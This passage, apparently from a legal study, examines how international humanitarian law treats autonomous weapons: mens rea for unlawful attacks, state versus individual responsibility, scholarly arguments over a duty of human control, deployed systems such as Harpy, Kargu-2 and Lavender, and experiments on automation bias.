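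An attack on civilians is a grave breach under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I only if the attacker acts "wilfully". In *Galić* (2003), the ICTY held that "wilfully" covers recklessness but not mere negligence. An attacker is reckless if they foresee that the attack may hit civilians and take that risk without justification, and negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen. The tribunal sentenced Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo, to 20 years in prison, and the appeal judges raised the sentence to life in 2006.

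The Rome Statute is stricter. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision lowers the standard. For a consequence such as a civilian's death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have read "will occur" to require virtual certainty, which excludes ordinary recklessness. Bo and colleagues note some debate over whether "intentionally" in the war crime of attacking civilians has the same meaning as in Article 30.

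The table applies these standards to a commander whose munition kills civilians.

| Commander's state of mind at launch | Breach by the state? | "Wilfully" (Additional Protocol I) | Default standard of the Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the munition to hit civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does not want to hit civilians but is virtually certain it will | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sees a serious risk and takes it without justification | Very likely | Yes, under *Galić* | Probably not |
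| Does not read a test report that would have revealed the risk | Probably | No | No |
| Takes every feasible precaution, but an unforeseeable fault occurs | No | No | No |

The third row is harder to apply to repeated launches. In the earlier illustration of munitions searching a road for six hours without an operator, the chance of at least one mistaken strike was 86 per cent, which is a grave risk but not a virtual certainty. If the commander orders the same search on three days, the chance rises to about 99.8 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew civilians would die. The defence could answer that a company building a long tunnel may be almost certain that some worker will die, yet we do not say it intends to kill anyone. No ruling discussed here settles which argument is right for an autonomous weapon.

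The treaties also differ on whether an attack must cause harm to be a war crime. Additional Protocol I requires that an unlawful attack kill or seriously injure someone. The Rome Statute does not require this for the crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians. A commander who recklessly launches a munition over a busy road and hits nobody therefore seems not to be criminally liable under either treaty, because the attack caused no death or serious injury and recklessness probably does not amount to intent under the Rome Statute. National criminal law may go further, since states define these crimes differently.

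The law is also unsettled on whether someone commits a war crime by failing to stop a weapon, for example if an operator sees a munition turning towards an ambulance and does not press the abort button. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when under a duty to do so, but the states that drafted the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. An operator with an abort button could therefore be charged for not pressing it. If the munition had no abort button, a prosecutor would have to prove that the user had a guilty state of mind at launch.

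### A breach for which nobody can be convicted

Mekele shows how a state can be responsible when no individual is guilty. Eritrea was responsible for the deaths, but the commission's findings alone would not have supported a conviction, even if prosecutors had later identified everyone involved. The third pilot was new and believed he had hit his target. If he released his bombs too early by mistake, or trusted a computer that someone had loaded with wrong data, he was at most negligent, and so was the person who loaded the data. The fourth pilot might have been reckless if he aimed at smoke over a town without checking what was burning, but the commission mentioned this only as a possibility. The deputy commander investigated poorly, but command responsibility requires a crime by his subordinates, and the commission found none.

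The rules of evidence also make it easier to establish a state's breach than an individual's crime. The commission required clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. It could also hold Eritrea's silence about the pilots against Eritrea, whereas the Rome Statute forbids judges to treat an accused person's silence as evidence of guilt. In *Chora*, the Hague court likewise stressed that a breach of IHL is not automatically a war crime. It had not found that the compound was a civilian object, only that the state had failed to justify treating it as a military one. The Dutch defence ministry had asked prosecutors to look into the bombing almost two years earlier, according to Al Arabiya (2022), but the prosecutors' question differed from the court's.

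Autonomous weapons are likely to produce more cases of this kind because they spread the decisions behind a strike over more people. A programmer may define a target profile too broadly, a reviewer may test it only on empty roads, and a commander may rely on the reviewer's report. Each may have been only careless, and the commander perhaps not even careless. Bo and colleagues describe state responsibility as collective and say each state must organise its chain of command so that people can comply with IHL. A court could hold the state responsible for the strike without deciding which of the three was most to blame.

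## Scholars on a separate duty to keep human judgement

The courts that ruled on mines, rockets and bombs never had to decide whether IHL contains a separate duty to keep human judgement over weapons. Scholars and humanitarian organisations have tried to derive one from the wording of Additional Protocol I, from administrative law, from soldiers' freedom not to shoot and from the principles of humanity. The independent-duty view succeeds only if at least one of these arguments establishes a duty that already binds states under IHL and that a party can breach at launch, even with a reliable weapon and no civilians nearby.

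### The people who "plan or decide upon an attack"

The ICRC's textual argument starts from the fact that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so people have to apply IHL on their behalf. Some rules specify which people. For example, Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC infers that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the machine's process is good enough.

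The ICRC adds that such judgements depend on context and values, which nobody can fully reduce to a formula. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target while doing so. A sensor might record the same movements in both cases. States disagree even about whether a white flag signals surrender or a request to negotiate.

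Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, argues that the law does not currently require a person to select and engage targets, although states might create such a requirement later. He bases this on a review of the views of scholars, non-governmental organisations and above all states, which found no consensus on the legal role of human decisions.

That inference works fairly well for customary law, which depends on general acceptance, but it is weaker for a treaty. Disagreement among the parties about what a clause requires does not make the less demanding reading correct. A court would still have to interpret the words in context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

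The phrase "plan or decide" in Article 57 supports the ICRC's position less than the ICRC suggests. Other parts of the article do not specify who must act. They provide that constant care "shall be taken" and that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended". The delegates who argued over "plan or decide" were concerned with which ranks would bear the burden, and had no reason to think about machines. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes in his article on precautions, calls the human-centred approach "merely a product of the history" of this law. On his account, the drafters assumed that attackers would be human but did not require it.

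Additional Protocol I has no provision requiring every weapon to have an operator. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, by contrast, explicitly requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. When manufacturers developed automated driving, the parties added an article, in force since 2022, that treats this requirement as met while a suitable automated system is driving.

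The ICRC also points out that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. This supports human responsibility, but makes it harder to find a separate duty of control in the text. The ICRC treats each attack as starting when the weapon is activated, so whoever activates it has already decided upon every strike that follows, and the phrase does not require anyone to stay in charge afterwards.

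The dispute matters most if software makes the legal assessment. Suppose a program at a command post compares traffic reports with a munition's target profile and indicates that a launch would be lawful. A duty officer presses the button without looking at the data or the result, and the munition hits nothing. On the ICRC's reading, the officer breached IHL because no human determined that the attack was lawful. Jensen would ask whether the program had carried out the analysis properly. He wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". In practice, an officer who checks nothing has usually also failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. A separate duty would change the result only if the officer's check could not have improved on the program's.

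### War as an exercise of executive power

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, found the existing debate unsatisfying. At one extreme, people judged autonomous weapons only by their results, and at the other they rejected the weapons whatever the results. Lieblich and Benvenisti proposed a different basis, taken from administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

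- A state that uses force in modern war exercises executive power over individuals.
- Officials who exercise such power must use proper discretion, which means considering the case in front of them.
- In combat, this duty continues until the moment of force.
- An autonomous weapon applies a decision that people fixed in a program beforehand, and it cannot exercise discretion of its own.

If all of this is right, using the weapon is unlawful even if it never hits a civilian.

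The claim about executive power fits some wars better than others. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2014), in *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, observed that most wars now involve a state fighting a non-state group, with no limits in space or time. A state that watches a province for years and kills suspected fighters one by one resembles a government acting against individuals, but two tank armies fighting each other do not. Rousseau thought war was a relation between states, not between individual people, and much of IHL still reflects that idea.

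A duty of discretion that comes from executive power may also conflict with the equality of belligerents, the principle that IHL imposes the same duties on every party to a conflict. The duty would bind the government but perhaps not rebels who govern nobody. The rebels could then lawfully launch a munition that the government could not.

Administrative law is mostly national law, so the duty would have to be a general principle that legal systems share and that also suits relations between enemies. National law offers some support for such a principle. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if the law permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. A decision to kill may require a great deal of assessment, so officials could hardly automate it under that standard.

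English administrative law allows fixed rules more readily. In the *British Oxygen* case, a ministry had refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords held that the ministry could follow such a rule if it remained willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A munition's program is also a fixed rule, and the people it is about to strike cannot present anything new, but neither can people under artillery fire.

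Bassok (2020), in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, objects that soldiers do not have a duty of constant discretion either. He relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an order as an "exclusionary reason", a reason to act that also displaces the recipient's own weighing of the arguments. In Bassok's view, the sole purpose of an order is to relieve soldiers of having to exercise administrative discretion. He thinks this explains why a soldier who commits a crime under orders may escape criminal liability.

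Bassok's objection is sound but incomplete, because a soldier's duty to obey has limits. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, soldiers can rely on an order as a defence only if they were legally obliged to obey it, if they did not know it was unlawful, and if it was not manifestly unlawful. A soldier ordered to fire at a column must therefore notice if it is made up of schoolchildren. Noticing this requires much less judgement than administrative discretion does, but a simple heat sensor cannot do it.

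Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument also has to deal with standing orders and ordinary long-range weapons.

| Practice | Did a person consider this particular target? | Can a person still hold back at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry with a standing order to fire on anyone who crosses the wire | Yes, the sentry | Yes |
| Missile without a data link, fired at a named depot | Yes, before launch | No |
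| Mortar fire at night on a stretch of enemy trench | No, only the place | No |
| The commander's loitering munition | No, only the type of vehicle and the area | No |

If discretion must continue until the strike, the standing order is acceptable, but the missile and most artillery are not. If considering the particular target before launch is enough, the missile is acceptable, but the mortar fire and the munition are not. Yet IHL does not require a mortar crew to consider each soldier in the trench. An attacker may strike combatants because they are combatants, unless they are wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of the fight.

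To condemn only the munition, Lieblich and Benvenisti would have to explain why choosing a place involves discretion but choosing a type of vehicle within an area does not. Their argument is strongest when a state hunts named or suspected individuals over a long period, because the decision then depends on facts about each person. It barely applies to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, because the gun exercises no power over anyone.

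### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow IHL at least as well as soldiers do. But they argue that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets without ever requiring it, so someone must be able to refrain. In their view, a person must therefore be in a position to intervene at some point while the weapon is engaging its target.

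One of their examples comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot, but he also felt that a man holding up his trousers was not a "Fascist" but a fellow creature. The law allowed Orwell to kill him, and a weapon would have fired if the soldier matched its target profile.

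People who tell such stories usually want to show the value of compassion. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) answers that we must then also count the soldiers who show no compassion and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid this objection by basing their argument on choice itself. Whether a soldier holds fire out of pity or on a whim, the outcome stays open until the soldier pulls the trigger. They connect this to dignity, because people need to believe that others have not settled their fate in advance. They also fear that autonomous weapons would attack every lawful target all the time, whereas human forces use only some of the force the law allows.

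IHL sets an upper limit on force, so a soldier can lawfully depart from that limit only by using less. But nobody has to exercise a permission case by case. A landowner with permission to fell an orchard may choose tree by tree or tell a contractor to clear the whole site. The commander in the test case could also have chosen not to launch the munition. Shany and Shereshevsky have to show that the law protects the choice at the moment of the strike as well as the choice to launch.

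Soldiers also have less freedom to hold fire than IHL alone would give them. IHL does not oblige them to attack a lawful target, but their own military law usually does once an officer gives the order. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the formal ability to refuse is enough, and that courts hold soldiers responsible for what they do even under heavy pressure. They reason the same way about software that recommends targets. A soldier who tends to defer to the software can still refuse, so their objection to autonomous weapons does not directly apply to it.

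This makes the duty rather thin, because an operator who approved forty recommendations an hour without thinking about any of them would satisfy it. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Jensen also quotes, think that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's signal, without understanding what is happening, has no substantive control. If they are right, formal choice does not provide what most supporters of human control want. It is also unclear whether formal choice gives the enemy much hope of mercy. Soldiers asleep in a barracks have none once someone has fired a missile at them from 500 kilometres away, but few lawyers would call the missile unlawful for that reason.

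Shany and Shereshevsky accept that other considerations could override their argument, especially if autonomous weapons performed dramatically better than people and greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that the argument would be weaker if engineers built weapons that obeyed IHL and sometimes held fire as a human would, although programmers would have scripted that restraint too. They see few signs that states plan to build such weapons.

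It is hard to say how much better the weapons would have to be. Suppose soldiers encounter 100 enemy fighters whom they may lawfully kill. They spare 5 of them and kill 8 civilians by mistake. Autonomous weapons in their place would spare no fighters and kill 3 civilians. Either way 103 people die, but with the weapons five fewer of the dead are civilians and five more are fighters. The special protection that IHL gives civilians seems to favour the weapons here. Shany and Shereshevsky would have to say how many civilian lives the possibility of mercy is worth. Because they allow this kind of weighing, they do not support the independent-duty view in its strict form.

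They are also cautious about existing IHL, finding it hard to identify any rule that explicitly requires human control or to maintain that the law already prohibits autonomous weapons without a specific agreement. A general principle of humanity might fill the gap. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities similarly derived from humanity and military necessity a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. Key states and commentators largely rejected that duty.

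Shany and Shereshevsky see a further risk in arguing from broad principles. If humanitarian lawyers stretch the principle of humanity, military lawyers may respond by stretching military necessity, for example to justify attacking an armed group's financial assets or refusing to let relief operations through. The two scholars would therefore prefer states to write new rules on human control.

Until then, they find firmer support in human rights law. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, discussed autonomous weapons in its General Comment 36 on the right to life. Shany was a member at the time. The committee thought weapons lacking human compassion and judgement raised difficult questions. It said states should not develop or use them without first establishing that their use would conform with the right to life.

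IHL usually takes priority over human rights law on the battlefield because it is more specialised. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that IHL does not deal with this aspect of dignity, just as it pays little attention to data protection, so human rights law could be the more specialised law on this point. They concede that the duty is in doubt even under human rights law, since the committee raised questions without answering them. They are also unsure whether states would accept their argument.

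Relying on human rights law changes the question, because a launch without human control might then violate the right to life while complying with IHL. The attacker may also deny that its human rights obligations cover people in enemy territory. In the test case, the munition fell into an empty field, so it is also hard to say whose right the commander violated.

### The Martens Clause and dignity

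Supporters who want to find the duty within IHL often turn to the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 and also appears in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. Under the clause, civilians and combatants keep the protection of principles derived from established custom, humanity and the public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover.

Human Rights Watch developed the argument at length in a 2018 report. It held that the Martens Clause applies because no treaty deals specifically with fully autonomous weapons. It considered these weapons contrary to the principles of humanity because a machine cannot feel compassion or understand the value of the life it takes. As evidence of the public conscience, it cited opposition from the public, scientists, religious leaders and governments. The late Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, objected on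 grounds of dignity. He wrote that the target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance, even a futile one, of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

Whether the Martens Clause supports a duty of human control depends on how it is read. Some lawyers treat it as a reminder that custom still binds states where a treaty is silent. On that reading, it would add no duty of control that custom did not already contain. Others use it to choose between interpretations of an existing rule, which might favour the ICRC's reading of "those who plan or decide". Only the broadest reading, which treats humanity and public conscience as sources of law in themselves, could create a separate duty. Shany and Shereshevsky note that the clause's scope and effects remain contested. The ICRC left the clause out of its 2025 paper.

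In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the Martens Clause an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but it could not conclude that every use of nuclear weapons would be unlawful. If the principles of humanity did not settle that question, they are unlikely on their own to make it unlawful to launch one small munition over a desert.

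Supporters and opponents also disagree about whether there is a gap for the clause to fill. An opponent can say that Articles 51 and 57 cover every attack with any weapon, so the clause does not apply. A supporter can answer that these articles do not specify who or what must make the decision. Both descriptions are accurate, so the disagreement is about whether the articles' silence leaves a gap or permits a machine to decide.

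Kurosaki argues that the Martens Clause instead supports autonomous weapons if they would reduce the effects on civilians, because its humanitarian purpose is to protect "the inhabitants and belligerents". A supporter of Human Rights Watch's position could reply that the remaining deaths would still lack dignity, even if there were fewer of them. But IHL protects dignity mainly through specific rules, such as the bans on humiliating treatment and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. These rules concern what happens to the victim and don't depend on who or what chose the target.

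Comparing autonomous weapons with other weapons also raises a problem for the idea of a separate duty. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that if programmers enable a weapon to carry out a lawful attack, it is not obvious how their decision differs morally from a soldier's. A mortar crew cannot see the people they kill and need not think about the value of any particular life. Heller says that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons rests on the idea that they are unacceptable because they are not human, and he challenges both the moral and practical versions of that idea.

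Human Rights Watch has mainly used these arguments to call for new law. Docherty told delegates in Geneva that the weapons' inability to comply with existing law was a major problem and that new law was the best solution. That inability would be a problem under the ordinary rules even without a duty of control. The Martens Clause may be a good reason to write a treaty, but it is a weak basis for saying that the commander in the test case broke the law.

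### The compliance view in its own terms

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which argued for a ban. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, began his reply with Seneca's line that a sword is only "a tool in the killer's hands". The line captures much of the compliance view, which holds that the law governs the person who uses the weapon and that autonomy is a feature of the tool.

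Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), argued that some autonomous systems could expose civilians to less danger than other weapons if states developed and regulated them properly. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), thought that states could adapt the existing law to these weapons. Neither group needed a special duty of human control, because an autonomous weapon that cannot distinguish its targets well enough is already unlawful under the ordinary rules.

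The moral case for this view is that distinction, proportionality and precautions exist to protect people, and a fatal mistake harms a civilian just as much whether a human or a machine makes it. Requiring human judgement even where a machine would make fewer errors would therefore lead to more civilian deaths. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable" about operating a weapon by hand, though he regarded human control as a useful means of applying the law.

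Heller adds that critics tend to compare machines with an idealised soldier. He and the legal scholar Lena Trabucco argued in 2022 that the debate downplays human limitations. A fair comparison would use real soldiers, including those who are exhausted, frightened or looking for revenge. If such soldiers misidentify one vehicle in twenty and a munition misidentifies one in a hundred, keeping a person in charge needs a justification other than civilian safety.

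This argument depends on the munition being that reliable, and somebody has to decide that it is and that the figure still holds at the place and time of the attack. If another program makes that decision, somebody has to decide whether to trust that program. IHL holds parties and people responsible, so a person eventually has to make a judgement. Supporters of the compliance view generally accept this, which is why they rely so heavily on the legal review of new weapons and on the commander's decision to use them.

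In *Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Charles Trumbull says he believes existing law can regulate these weapons, but he expects states to have to reconcile IHL's focus on human decisions with machines that make some of those decisions. Sigrid Redse Johansen takes a middle position in *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (2018). She argues that the law requires a human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle because it measures an attack by what a reasonable military commander would do, but she leaves open where in the cycle that assessment must come.

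This middle position seems the best account of the present law. It explains why IHL addresses people without adding a rule that they must supervise every strike. It leaves room for a small duty of human judgement, which a party would breach if nobody assessed the attack at any stage. But such a party would almost always breach the duty to take precautions as well. The small duty would change the outcome of a case only if a machine had made every assessment, including of its own reliability, and had made them all correctly.

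### Control over a weapon's whole life

Marta Bo (2025) rejects a strict division between humans and autonomous weapons. People are involved with these weapons long before a launch. Trabucco (2025) therefore treats human control as spread over the weapon's life cycle, so that the work of designers and testers counts along with the commander's decisions.

In a 2019 statement that Jensen quotes, the United Kingdom similarly said that control comes from the "cumulative effect of multiple safeguards" during development and use. It added that direct human involvement in every detailed action might be neither practical nor desirable.

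On this account, a weapon can be under human control while nobody is watching it, which mostly helps the compliance view. The account does not fit the version of the independent-duty view that requires a live human decision. Shany and Shereshevsky exclude design and deployment from their definition of control because they think only a person who can intervene during the engagement preserves the choice they value. A defender of the independent-duty view could still argue for a duty to exercise some control at some stage, but almost every launch would satisfy that duty, because someone wrote the target profile and someone chose where to send the weapon.

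The life-cycle account can also help someone who holds the breach-at-launch view find the fault. Suppose two forces launch identical munitions that nobody can recall. The first force wrote the target profile, tested it on similar roads, trained its crews and set a one-hour limit. The second captured a crate of the munitions and does not know what their sensors respond to. The first force has exercised a good deal of control and the second very little. If civilians might be on the road, the second launch is unlawful without any separate duty of control, because existing rules already prohibit it as an indiscriminate attack.

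Sometimes the fault occurs before the commander plans the launch. Suppose the first force installs a software update that changes how the munition recognises vehicles, and nobody retests the munition. The commander relies on the old test report and plans the launch carefully. Jensen's account of weapons reviews includes follow-up reviews for systems that may change on the battlefield, and this kind of update needs one just as much. The commander may have done everything feasible, but if the state is a party to Additional Protocol I, it may already have breached its duty under Article 36 to review the weapon.

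## Deployed weapons and experiments on human supervision

When an armed force says a person supervised its weapon, it may mean that an operator studied every target, or only that someone sat near an off switch. Whichever view of the law is right, a court would need to know who or what chose the target, what the operator could see, how long the operator had to decide, and whether an order to stop would have reached the weapon in time.

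### Guns and interceptors with a supervisor

Most autonomous weapons in use leave people more control than the loitering munition in the test case does. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many stay in one place, and operators who can intervene supervise almost all of them in real time, with mines the main exception. The supervised weapons include close-in guns on ships and active protection systems, which shoot down rockets before they hit a vehicle.

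How much a supervisor can do depends on the time available. If an anti-ship missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship's radar detects it 15 kilometres away, the crew has 50 seconds, which may be enough to notice that the ship's gun is tracking a friendly helicopter instead. A rocket fired at a tank from 150 metres away at the same speed arrives in half a second. Nobody has time to judge or veto that interception, so the tank's commander supervises by deciding when the system is on, and may switch it off while infantry are walking alongside.

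Operators also make mistakes with the time they have. Two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to failures in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, and partly to an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* had full control when they shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

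### Weapons that search alone

The Israeli-made Harpy has no supervisor once it is in the air. An article from The Verge, reproduced in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's case study for the ICRC's online casebook, describes how it works. A crew launches the Harpy from the ground towards an area where it can circle for up to nine hours. It scans for the emissions of air-defence radars and dives onto any it finds. Troops often switch off their radars to avoid attack, and the long flight time lets the Harpy wait until they switch them on again.

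The Harpy's user chooses the area and the type of target, but gives up the choice of the individual radar and the power to stop the attack. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in the article, notes that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. The target profile therefore makes the weapon unlikely to mistake a passer-by for a target, but it does not protect people near an actual radar. If an enemy crew parks its radar beside a block of flats eight hours into the flight, the Harpy will attack it there, even though the commander assessed the area before launch.

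The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. An operator can fly it by hand or let its machine vision steer, which makes it hard to prove whether a person or the software was in control during an attack. Its manufacturer, STM, says that it uses machine learning against vehicles and people. Combatants and military vehicles are much harder to distinguish from civilians and their vehicles than military radar signals are from civilian ones.

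In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the UN-backed Libyan government drove back those of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Several news outlets took this to mean that a machine might have hunted people on its own for the first time.

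The panel did not say, however, that any Kargu-2 had attacked while disconnected from its operator, or that one had killed anybody. The word "or" leaves open which weapon struck which convoy, and a weapon that can work without a link may still have had one. The government's forces also used howitzers and rocket launchers, so, as Jack McDonald of King's College London observed, it is hard to attribute casualties to any one system. Kallenborn thought the report heavily implied autonomous use, but he also said that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. Witnesses on the ground therefore could not have determined which mode it was in, though recorded software settings or radio signals might show this.

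Proof of autonomous use would not show whether the attack was lawful either. Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets while they remain in the fight. On the view that the breach occurs at launch, an investigator would also have to find out whether the software could recognise a soldier with raised hands and whether civilians were using the same road.

### Drones that finish an attack after jamming

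In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals so heavily that small attack drones often lose contact with their pilots near the end of the flight. Engineers have responded with software that completes the attack. In the simplest version, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video screen while the link still works. The software then follows the marked shape from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the picture.

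Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues write in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that autonomous drones able to track and engage enemies without human interaction have played a key role in Ukraine's strategy. That description fits two quite different cases. A person may choose the target before the link fails, or the drone may lose its link and then look for something to attack.

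Suppose a pilot marks a truck as the target when the drone is 800 metres away from it, and jamming immediately cuts the link. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone takes about 29 seconds to reach the truck. The pilot can no longer call off the attack, just as a gunner cannot call back a fired shell, but the pilot chose this specific truck and saw it less than half a minute before the strike. Like a guided missile, such a drone falls outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

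Suppose the drone loses its link three kilometres from the front, with no target marked, and its software searches for ten minutes for anything that resembles a military truck. It is then an autonomous weapon, like the loitering munition in the test case, and raises the same questions about its target profile and who else drives trucks in the area.

The two cases can be hard to distinguish in flight. If the marked truck passes behind a barn and a similar truck emerges, the software may follow the second truck, which nobody chose. A single drone may also have both modes. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* notes that crews usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, although some of the weapons appear able to apply force without it. A sales brochure or a captured drone may therefore show what the weapon could do, but the legal question depends on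 which mode the crew selected and when the link failed.

Jamming can make a radio link infeasible, but both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot interrupt. If a unit had a suitable cable drone on hand but sent a searching drone over a road with civilian traffic instead, it would have to explain that choice. It might have a good reason, since the cable limits range and can snag or break.

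### Software that recommends targets to people

Some software analyses intelligence and proposes targets, but leaves the attack to people. The ICRC treats such decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons. Their use shows that a person can formally approve each strike while exercising little control over it.

During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used systems called Gospel and Lavender to help generate targets. Lavender gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group, according to the NZ Herald. *Black Box Warfare (2026)*, a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, states that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. The study also cites reports that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds.

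The Israeli military rejected this account when it first appeared in April 2024. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE similarly says that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

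If they are right, the important human decision came earlier, when someone set the score at which a person became a potential target. For example, if the people on a list of 37,000 had on average a 90 per cent chance of being fighters, about 3,700 of them would be civilians. An analyst could spend an hour on each name and still approve many of those civilians if the rules treated 90 per cent as good enough. An investigator therefore needs to know more than how long each review took. The NZ Herald also reports that intelligence given to senior leaders did not show how it had been derived, including whether it came from human analysts. A commander who doesn't know that can hardly judge how far to trust it.

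The length of the review is still relevant to what was feasible. The table shows how long a hypothetical staff of 50 reviewers, each working eight hours a day, would need to review 37,000 names.

| Time per name | Total hours | Days for 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | About 206 | Half a day |
| 5 minutes | About 3,083 | About 8 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | About 93 |

On these figures, the size of the list alone would not have forced anyone to decide in 20 seconds. To justify such short reviews, a state would have to show another reason, such as a target about to disappear, a shortage of trained analysts, or earlier checks that had already covered most of the work.

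American practice raises the same issue on a larger scale. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, one US Army corps used the Maven Smart System with about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. US Central Command has since reportedly used the system extensively in the war against Iran. If the output is the same, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as much of it, and has less time for each target unless the software reliably does most of the checking. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies to a commander who acts on an AI recommendation in under 90 seconds.

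More time would not solve every problem. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers agents built on large language models, which could combine sensor feeds, decide which reports to trust, and send drones to look for more. If a radar measured a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera measured 38, the agent would decide whether they had detected one vehicle or two. The officer would see only the combined result. Davidovic argues that human judgement at that stage has little effect, because the software has already made the important interpretations. She accepts that it is unclear how far armed forces have progressed with such agents, although a US defence strategy of January 2026 calls for developing them for battle management and targeting.

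Her argument is persuasive where the officer cannot access the underlying reports, but weaker if the officer can open the two speed readings and has time to do so. Human intelligence staff also filter and interpret what a commander sees, and IHL has never required commanders to read every raw report.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. If automation bias were strong and universal, a human veto would be a weak safeguard. Experiments have produced very different results, partly because the tasks differed so much.

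Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found the strongest effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw eight images in succession, for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent.

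These figures suggest that participants did not simply obey the robot but had some sense of when they were mistaken. If they had been right equally often before the robot disagreed, the two accuracy rates imply that they abandoned about 53 per cent of their correct answers and about 72 per cent of their wrong ones. Still, it would be alarming if a real operator gave up half of their correct identifications because of a random opinion. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task was not meant to reproduce military targeting procedures.

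Horowitz and Kahn had earlier tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. After AI advice, the predicted chance of changing the answer was 19 per cent for people least familiar with AI, 29 per cent for those with some familiarity, and 22 per cent for the most familiar. These figures include changes towards both right and wrong answers, so they measure the influence of the advice more than error.

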